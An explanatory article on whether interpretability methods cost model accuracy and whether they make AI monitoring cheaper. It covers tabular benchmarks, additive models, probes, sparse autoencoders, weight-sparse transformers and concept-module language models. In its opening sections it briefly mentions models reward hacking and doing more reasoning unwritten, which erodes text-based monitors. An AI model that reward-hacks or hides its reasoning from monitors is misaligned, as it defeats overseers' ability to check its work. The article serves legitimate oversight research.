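# Effects of interpretability methods on model accuracy and on the cost of monitoring AI systems

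## What is being claimed, and how can it be tested?

Interpretability methods are techniques for understanding how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. They are needed because the most capable models are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions or billions of numerical weights learned in training. Nobody wrote those weights as rules, so a bank that uses such a model to reject a loan application may be unable to tell the applicant why. Many people call the field explainable AI. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as does most of the literature.

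Besides fairness and legal accountability, advocates of interpretability promise two practical gains. The accuracy claim is that understanding a model improves its results, and the oversight claim is that it makes the model cheaper to check. Vendors make both claims. IBM's page *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) promises that a business can "troubleshoot and improve model performance" and also cut the cost of manual inspection and of errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the oversight claim in its risk-management framework, *AI RMF 1.0* (January 2023), in a sentence that says explainable systems "can be debugged and monitored more easily" but cites no study. Researchers have similar hopes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts monitoring and better training among the goals of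 mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies a network's internal computations.

Both claims are plausible. Models often learn shortcuts that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. This is known as the Clever Hans problem, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. Suppose a model detects pneumonia partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its X-rays. A developer who sees that the model relies on the mark can remove it from the images and retrain the model, which should then do better at other hospitals. Mumuni and Mumuni describe this kind of debugging as a way to improve accuracy.

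The engineering argument for the oversight claim is that a network already computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes an input, so a monitoring program can read them without having to compute them itself. On this basis, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) advertises "efficient, real-time detection" of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating on the task. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, as IBM does.) The alternative to reading activations may also be getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic expect to catch less by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

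Many people believe, however, that interpretability reduces accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni describe the usual view, in which rule sets and linear models are easy to understand but weak on complex tasks, while deep networks are strong on those tasks but hard to understand. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) calls the supposed loss an "interpretability tax" and argues that it is avoidable because it comes from treating explanation and prediction as separate objectives. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe an ongoing dispute over whether the trade-off is common in practice. Part of the disagreement is real, but part of it arises because people use "accuracy" to mean different things.

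### Whose accuracy, and which cost?

A model's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right on data that was not used to train it. A monitor is a system that scores a model's inputs, outputs or activations to flag problems. Its accuracy is separate from the model's, so an excellent monitor can be used with a poor model. A third measure is the accuracy of a person working with AI, such as a doctor who sees the model's suggestion and makes the final decision. The doctor may accept a wrong suggestion (overreliance) or overrule a correct one, so the pair can do worse than the model alone.

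"Cost" needs the same care, because monitoring has three kinds of cost. The first is its marginal cost, which is the computation it takes beyond running the model. The second is the time people spend reviewing what the monitor flags. The third comes from the errors the monitor misses, and other people usually bear it. If missed errors are left out, using no monitor will always appear cheapest.

Explanations also add costs, though practitioners quoted in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) disagree about how much these matter. One called counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the input that would have altered the decision, "a very expensive search if it's a big model". Another, at a bank with few AI applications, reported no major costs, while a third, working at larger volume, had to watch the number of calls to the model.

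### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Even with a 2% false-positive rate, more than two thirds of the flagged conversations (198 of 288) are harmless, because harmless conversations are so much more common.

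Now replace this monitor with one that needs a hundredth of the computation, catches the same 90 harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 4%. It flags 486 conversations instead of 288. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the review takes 40.5 hours instead of 24. The operator has saved computation and spent human time. Raising the threshold for a flag would bring the hours back down, but then more than 10 harmful conversations would probably get through. Whether the cheap monitor is cheaper depends on what an hour of review costs and how much harm a miss does. (An operator can also put the two monitors in sequence, in what engineers call a cascade.)

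Because the threshold is adjustable, researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on it. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use, because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. For a system that handles millions of harmless conversations a day, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is usually more informative.

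### The methods

Some models are interpretable by design, in that a person can follow how they compute a prediction. The plainest is the linear model,

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ,

where each coefficient k gives the weight of one input feature. A generalized additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve,

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

so that risk can, say, rise with age up to 60 and then level off, and a person can plot each curve and look at it. Even here the reading is less direct than it seems. When two features move together, as income and house price do, the coefficients no longer show reliably what each one contributes, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out. Designers can also push for features that people understand. *Improving Explanations* (2026) did so on two datasets, and accuracy fell somewhat. The explanations looked clearer "at face value", but the study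 had not yet collected feedback from users, so it measured the loss and only presumed the gain.

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of a prediction by a model that was not built to be understood. LIME, one popular method, fits a small linear model that imitates the original model around a single input. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the input features, and a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that influenced the prediction. Garouani and colleagues report the criticism that LIME and SHAP only approximate the model they are meant to explain, and add that the standard open-source versions scale poorly to large datasets.

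Other methods work on the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect some property from them, for instance that the user is asking for help with a crime. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The vector x holds the activations at one point in the network, often several thousand numbers. The probe's weights w and offset b come from training on labelled examples. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and the offset. The sigmoid function σ maps this sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Running a probe requires white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights and activations. A customer who can only send queries and read replies has black-box access and cannot run a probe.

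A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of active features drawn from a very large learned set. In the basic version it computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Wx + c), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector as x̂ = Df + d. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for something a person can name, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

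Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, typically by adding a multiple of some direction v, so that an activation x becomes x + αv. If v points from rude replies towards polite ones, a positive α should make the model more polite. Steering can directly raise or lower the model's accuracy because it changes the model's behaviour, which probes and sparse autoencoders don't do when people use them only to read activations.

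### Why an explanation cannot make a prediction better by itself

A post-hoc explanation cannot change the accuracy of the model it explains. Write the prediction as ŷ = f(x), where x is now the model's input, and the explanation as z = E(ŷ, x). The explainer E runs after f has finished, and its output is not fed back into f. If the model is right on 870 of 1,000 test cases, it is right on the same 870 whether or not anyone computes an explanation. Any gain has to come from someone or something that uses the explanation, which claims that explanations improve models often ignore.

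Developers can use an explanation to change the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals each looked at one of three explanation dashboards, edited the training data accordingly and retrained the model. One dashboard described the dataset, another described the model through feature-importance scores and decision rules, and a hybrid did both. The hybrid led to significantly higher accuracy after retraining, though this is the accuracy of a new model trained on different data.

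A person can also use the explanation to make better decisions without any change to the model, though Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideally rational decision-maker who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. Finally, a human or automatic monitor can use the explanation to catch bad outputs before they do damage, which reduces the number of mistakes that get through but not the number the model makes.

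### What would count as a fair test?

In the Bhattacharya study, as summarised, all three groups had explanations, so the result ranks kinds of explanation. It does not show whether professionals with no explanation would have done as well given the same data and the same time to clean it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls the general habit of comparing interpretability methods only with one another, and leaving out the ordinary alternatives, "grading on a curve". For language models, those alternatives are mainly prompting (putting instructions in the input) and fine-tuning (further training on examples). The omission matters because both often beat the interpretability methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

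A fair test gives every method the same task and the same budget for labelled data, engineering time and computation, and it includes the best method that doesn't use interpretability. If a probe trained on 10,000 labelled conversations is compared with a language model given a one-line prompt, the experiment may mostly measure the benefit of the labelled data.

*The Projected Total Economic Impact™ Of Explainable AI And Model Monitoring* (Forrester Consulting, 2020), commissioned by IBM, projects 35% to 50% less monitoring effort and 15% to 30% more accurate models, but it is a weak test of both claims. Forrester interviewed four IBM customers and projected the benefits for an imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue. The customers had previously had no explanation or monitoring tools, and IBM's product bundled explanations with automated reporting, so an automated dashboard without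 explanations might have saved as much effort. Some of the saving came from handing the monitoring to other staff, such as data engineers. Forrester assumed the accuracy gain and multiplied it by profit in a spreadsheet; it did not measure accuracy on a test set. It also did not evaluate what the product cost.

The choice of baseline also determines which question an experiment answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to try simple methods first and to design new ones only when those have failed. Its simple methods include prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, but also probing and steering. This is sensible advice for choosing a tool, but because probing is itself an interpretability method, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can do worse than an ordinary probe without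 the result counting against interpretability in general. A better result than the probe's would not show that either method beats a monitor that only reads text. The team had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier people can understand should be more robust, but they mostly did not.

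## Do interpretable models predict less accurately on tabular data?

Tabular data comes in rows and columns, and each column means something by itself, such as a patient's age or the floor area of a house. Banks, hospitals and public agencies base many decisions on such data. They often predict with random forests, which average many decision trees; boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees (common programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost); or neural networks. People call all of these models black boxes because even someone who can read every number in the model can't follow how it reaches a prediction. This is a looser sense of the term than in "black-box access".

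The case for a trade-off is partly mathematical. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the training of an interpretable model as a search for the f that minimises

average loss(f) + C · penalty(f), subject to a constraint on f.

The loss measures errors, the penalty grows as the model gets harder to understand, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for simplicity. If the constraint is, for example, "at most ten rules", the best model that meets it can never fit the training data better than the best model of any kind. On new data the restriction can help, because a very flexible model may have fitted noise. The mathematics therefore allows interpretable models to be less accurate but doesn't determine by how much.

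### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate. She and her colleagues write that "there is no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" if one considers the whole process of turning raw data into decisions.

One of their reasons is that a dataset rarely has a single best model. Often a great many different models have almost the same error, a collection that statisticians call the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The larger this set is, the likelier it is to contain a model that people can understand, and then the restriction costs next to nothing. Older evidence points the same way. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a 2020 paper of that title, recalls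 Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. (Whether the missing tenth matters depends on the application.)

Rudin and colleagues also blame poor algorithms for part of interpretable models' reputation for inaccuracy. The classic way to build a decision tree is greedy. It picks the best first question, then the best next one, and never goes back to fix a bad choice. On a small textbook dataset, a greedy tree with 16 leaves got 69.4% of test cases right. An algorithm that searched for the best tree overall found a 9-leaf tree that was easier to read and got 73.2% right.

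Their last argument is that interpretability makes models more accurate, because people who see what a model relies on can fix the data, the features or the objective and train again, as with the scanner's mark on the X-rays. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require over 130 inputs, and typing errors in those inputs have affected its results, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a tiny decision tree with a couple of variables.

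I expect the data argument is right in some cases, but it is hard to test because nearly all benchmarks hold the data fixed. A proper test would give two teams the same messy data and let only one of them use readable models. People can also find faults in data without a readable model. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) found leaked information about the outcome, and houses listed with 33 bedrooms, during ordinary exploration of two public-policy datasets for *It's Just Not That Simple*.

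Rudin and colleagues claim that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data, and that it is often difficult even to beat logistic regression, a linear model passed through the sigmoid function. They concede that very small models almost always lose some accuracy and that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, though they believe interpretable networks can match less interpretable ones there.

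### How an additive model works

The strongest interpretable competitor on tables is usually a generalized additive model. Besides one curve per feature, modern versions include a few terms for chosen pairs:

g(ŷ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

The function g puts the prediction on a scale where effects add up. If ŷ is a probability, g is usually the log-odds, ln(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)), and the sigmoid function σ converts the sum back to a probability. A person can plot the pair term as a heatmap.

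A hypothetical model predicts the risk that a patient returns to hospital within a month from age, blood pressure and diabetes. Its starting value β₀ is −3.0. For a 70-year-old with low blood pressure and diabetes, the age curve adds 1.2, the blood-pressure curve 0.6 and diabetes 0.4. The pair term for age and blood pressure adds another 0.3, because low blood pressure is more dangerous in old people. The sum is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) gives a risk of about 38%. Without the pair term, the sum would be −0.8 and the risk about 31%. A doctor can check each of these five numbers and identify any that seem wrong.

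The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which appears in most of the benchmarks below, builds its curves from small decision trees. It takes one feature at a time, fits a small tree on that feature to the remaining errors, and adds the tree to the feature's curve. It cycles through the features many times. A separate routine selects the feature pairs.

Some patterns are out of reach. Suppose three drugs are harmless alone and in any pair but dangerous together. Write s(1,1,0) for the model's score when a patient takes the first two drugs only. Any model made of single curves and pairs must satisfy

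s(0,0,0) + s(1,1,0) + s(1,0,1) + s(0,1,1) = s(1,0,0) + s(0,1,0) + s(0,0,1) + s(1,1,1),

because each value of each curve and each pair term occurs equally often on both sides. If the true score is 4 for all three drugs and 0 otherwise, the left side is 0 and the right side is 4, so no choice of curves can fit. A decision tree handles this case with three questions. A designer can also add a three-way term to the additive model, but it is much harder to draw, and a model with dozens of such terms is no longer something a person can check.

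### How large is the gap on ordinary benchmarks?

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. It tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, and seven on 79 datasets where the task was to choose between two classes. Some methods were tested on both tasks, so the total of 16 counts them twice. The researchers tuned every method separately on each dataset, and limited decision trees to a depth of six so that people could still read them.

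The methods ranked in a clear order at predicting numbers, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, at the top and plain linear models near the bottom. Both leading methods also stayed near the top when the researchers changed the distribution of outcomes between training and test data. On two-class problems, the EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes (a simple probability model) did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that nothing about a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. Some of the more readable models took far longer to train. Searching for optimal small trees, for example, took about a hundred times as long as building trees greedily.

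This comparison didn't include a black-box model, so it doesn't measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. But it does affect how one should read other studies, because anyone who uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will overestimate the accuracy gap.

Several smaller studies include both interpretable and black-box models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that compared seven additive models with five black boxes on 20 datasets. The benchmark's results challenge the usual trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) reports a case in which additive models with pairwise interaction terms predicted pneumonia risk about as well as black boxes.

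Selbæk and Hammer (2026) give a more exact estimate in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They used 13 real datasets, eight of them classification tasks, and repeated each train-test split 20 times. On the classification tasks, black boxes reached an average AUROC of 0.917 and a linear model reached 0.883. An additive model with one smooth curve per feature reached 0.900, closing half the gap between them.

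Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining 0.017 to interactions between features. Their additive model had no pair terms, so an EBM might have recovered some of it. But 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and a practitioner would choose the best of the four for each dataset, which would widen the gap. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

They also prove that when features are independent, the best post-hoc summary of a black box using one curve per feature misses exactly the share of the model's variation that comes from interactions. Someone who explains a black box this way loses as much understanding of the interactions as someone who fits an additive model, but the black box can still use them to predict.

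### The measure of accuracy matters, and so does the measure of understanding

Bell and colleagues trained black-box and interpretable models to predict which students would fail, using 1,044 Portuguese school records, and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the tax office could inspect only a quarter of the houses. So they measured both overall accuracy and precision in the top quarter, which is the share of cases flagged in that quarter that were actually positive.

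| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The interpretable model is almost as accurate overall as the black box, but fewer of its flags are correct. This matters to the tax office because it can't inspect every house. Out of 100 flags, 85 would be correct with the black box, compared with 78 with the interpretable model.

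The same study tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. For each task, 168 people who worked in schools or real estate saw one black box and one interpretable model. They had to predict the model's output for a given case and name the feature that mattered most to it. The two kinds of model did not differ significantly on either task, and people found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree named the feature at the top, even when another mattered more.

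This result challenges the assumption that simple models are easy to understand, but it doesn't show that the most accurate model was also the clearest. The black box in the user study was a random forest, whose precision on the housing data was 0.78, the same as the decision tree's. XGBoost scored 0.85, but no participant saw it. Every participant also received a list of the model's most important features, so even the "unexplained" black box came with some explanation. The study measured understanding, not whether participants made better decisions with the model's advice.

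Another difficulty is how broadly to define "interpretable". In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a neural network on tables, used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite its activations as features, and named the features with short rules, such as "unmarried, under 37 and less than 12 years of education". The model's prediction is a weighted sum of these features. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of real cases found, averaged over the classes.

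| Dataset | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Hand gestures | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Forest type | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |

Logistic regression is hard to beat on credit risk data but performs very poorly on gesture data, so the claim that all algorithms perform similarly on tabular data should be limited to easier datasets. I doubt that Rudin would count XNNTab as a model people can follow, though it seems to offer accuracy on harder datasets without losing interpretability. A single prediction on the forest dataset used 115 active features on average, and the rules describe only some of the cases in which a feature is active.

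### Foundation models have widened the gap

Since 2025, the best black-box models for tabular data have been tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on a huge number of datasets, often synthetic. The user gives the network a training table along with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without further training.

The main public comparison is TabArena, a leaderboard with 51 datasets that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91% of their comparisons, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). When *TabArena* (2025) appeared, a tuned EBM, the leading additive model, had 1,292 points and ranked around the middle of the list. It was far above the best linear model (919) but behind LightGBM (1,532) and a neural network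 called RealMLP (1,569). The Elo formula implies that the EBM would beat a default random forest on about 84% of datasets and lose to LightGBM on about 80%. So the EBM usually lost to the best black boxes even before the newest models arrived.

Foundation models have since taken the top of the rankings, so Rudin and colleagues' 2021 statement that neural networks "generally find no advantage" on tables is out of date. In the ranking that *Thinking in Depth* (2026) published in October, the foundation model TabFM had 1,883 points and the former leader, RealMLP, had 1,558. With that gap, TabFM would beat RealMLP about 87% of the time. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) ranked another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, first among 99 methods, with wins in 95% of its comparisons. Ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable, because they depend on which methods are included.

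Elo counts wins but ignores their size, which is moderate here. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Foundation models also lose on some datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), an older foundation model, TabPFNv2, beat XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.844 against 0.828) but lost on two sets of intensive-care records (0.773 against 0.819, and 0.741 against 0.792).

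Foundation models can also improve interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that outputs the curves of an additive model directly. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to decide which interactions an EBM should include. The method hides combinations of features from TabPFN, records which combinations change its prediction for each row, and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM. On small regression datasets, the resulting EBM had an average rank of 2.26 among six models, ahead of XGBoost, a standard black box, at 3.30 but behind TabPFN itself at 1.63.

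### What the lost accuracy costs

A few points of accuracy may be worth giving up if the explanation saves money elsewhere. Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, worked out when this happens for models that predict machine failures. Let f be the cost of an unexpected failure and m the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. Each correct alarm saves f − m, and each false alarm wastes m. With TP correct and FP false alarms, the model pays for itself if

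TP · (f − m) > FP · m, which is the same as m/f < TP/(TP + FP).

The right-hand side is the model's precision. If an explanation identifies which part the mechanic should look at, maintenance costs αm instead of m, with α below 1.

Hughes and colleagues used published results on engine faults to compare the cost-efficiency of models. For one fault, a neural network had a precision of 0.9986 and a linear model had 0.647. They calculate that the linear model would be as cost-efficient as the network if its explanations cut maintenance costs by 35.3%.

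Suppose 100 machines are going to fail. A failure costs 6,000 and preventive maintenance costs 1,000, so each missed failure loses 5,000. A black box catches all 100 failures, an interpretable model catches 90, and each also raises 10 false alarms. The interpretable model's 10 missed failures lose 50,000. It leads to 100 maintenance jobs (90 necessary, 10 not), so to make up for this loss, its explanations must improve repairs enough to save 500 per job, half the normal cost.

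If a failure costs 12,000 instead, the same 10 misses lose 110,000. Even explanations that made repairs free could not make up the difference, because the entire maintenance bill is only 100,000. Hughes and colleagues find a similar limit in simulated data, where no explanation was good enough for the less accurate model to catch up when maintenance cost less than 22% of a failure. Interpretable models are therefore hardest to justify on cost where failures are far more expensive than prevention. When maintenance is nearly as expensive as failure, false alarms also cancel out the savings.

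The framework's weak point is α. Hughes and colleagues calculated how much an explanation would have to save a mechanic, but did not measure how much it does save. They also assume that the black box comes with no useful explanation, which is doubtful because anyone can compute SHAP scores for it. If those scores saved 200 on each of the black box's 110 jobs in the first example, the interpretable model would have to save 720 per job instead of 500.

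## What does it cost to build a language model that people can inspect?

A language model reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nobody has found a short list of rules or an additive model that does this well. Developers who want an inspectable language model therefore start from a neural network, nearly always a transformer, and change how they train or run it. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each place.

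Much of the drawback of building a language model that people can inspect is higher loss, which means the model predicts text less well. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 nats, and one that always gives it 20% has a loss of 1.61 nats.

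### Forcing most of the weights to zero

In an ordinary or "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each neuron has thousands of connections, and a single behaviour can involve much of the network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a computation can't easily be spread across many neurons.

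To measure whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it alone. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the current input. The circuit then had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Disabling only the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

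The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit decides whether a list is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. So the method can find errors that dense models also make, but interpreting each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers did this for only three tasks.

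Making the model clearer also makes it less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same recovers some of the lost capability. It improves both the loss and the circuits, because training has more places to put each nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models, in which most weights are zero, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. At that ratio, a model that would ordinarily cost $10,000 to train would cost between $1 million and $10 million. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these circuits gain nothing from zeros scattered at random. On Nvidia's H100, they perform about 989 trillion operations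 a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software could reduce the penalty, but the researchers think it can't remove it. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how far interpretability extends beyond a few chosen tasks. They set a single weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if, averaged over ten new samples of text, this reversed at least three quarters of the effect of setting it to zero, and restoring it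 everywhere else reversed at most a quarter.

| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison, and between them sparsity raised the share of weights for which a short rule passed about sixfold. Even in the best model, though, no short rule passed for 85% of the surviving weights. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

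Sparse models may be cheaper to use as tools for studying dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "double quote" signal to "single quote" and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. The effect was weaker on the only other task they tried. A company using this method would pay for an extra model to study but could keep the efficient dense model for its customers. The researchers suggest limiting such a study to a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a large model does would cost too much.

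### Passing every prediction through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable language models, changes much less of the network. It adds a "concept module" between the transformer and the output layer. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it, the module takes the transformer's final activation vector h and splits it into three parts:

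h = k̂ + û + ε.

The part k̂ comes from known concepts, which have names such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Each known concept i has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ. The part û is a similar sum over unknown concepts, which have no names and which the model discovers in training. The residual ε is whatever the other two parts leave out.

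The output layer then scores each possible next token y by multiplying h by a vector W for that token, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W.

As an invented example, suppose a model completing a recipe gives the token "olive" a score of 5.8. The concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.9 and a product K·W of 4, so it contributes 3.6. "Gardening" contributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the unknown concepts contribute 1.4, and the residual contributes 0.5. A person can read off these contributions as in an additive model and see that most of the score came from "Mediterranean cuisine".

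Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 known concepts and used a small language model to label about 11 billion passages of training text with them. Training then rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts, for capturing the remainder with unknown concepts, and for keeping the two sets from overlapping. Labelling requires computation that an ordinary model doesn't need. A model with 0.6 billion weights performs roughly 2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²¹, operations to read 1.5 trillion tokens. That is about 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling-8B, not counting the work of creating the library.

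The module takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. In a model with 10 million weights, it would take up 89%, because the library stays the same size while the rest of the model shrinks.

### How large is the gap in loss?

To find out what the module costs in capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same data. Two were autoregressive, which means that they write from left to right. Two were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and can work on several at once. One family of each kind had the concept module and the other did not. For each family, the researchers found the best loss at four training budgets and fitted a power law,

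L = a · C⁻ᵇ,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and b measures how fast the loss falls.

The company's own summary, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes the result as the "same slope and a small constant gap". That would be good news for interpretability, because even a small percentage gap in loss takes a lot of compute to close, and a growing gap would soon become unaffordable. Suppose the interpretable model's loss is always 1% higher. To match an ordinary model trained with compute C, it needs a larger budget C′ such that

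1.01 · a · C′⁻ᵇ = a · C⁻ᵇ, and so C′/C = 1.01^(1/b).

If b is 0.05, the exponent 1/b is 20 and 1.01²⁰ is 1.22, so the interpretable model needs 22% more compute to make up a 1% difference.

| Loss is higher by | Compute needed if b = 0.05 | Compute needed if b = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times | 1.15 times |
| 2% | 1.49 times | 1.33 times |
| 5% | 2.65 times | 2.01 times |

The measured slopes differ slightly, however. In the autoregressive pair, b was 0.060 without the module and 0.070 with it. In the diffusion pair, it was 0.053 and 0.072. The 90% confidence intervals don't overlap in either pair. Since the interpretable models improved faster, the gap shrank over the range tested, which is a more favorable result than the company's slogan claims. But the trend can't continue indefinitely, or the interpretable models would overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues think the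 interpretable models' slopes are too steep because the smallest of these models use so much of their capacity on the fixed concept library. If so, results from the small models are little help in predicting the gap for a large one.

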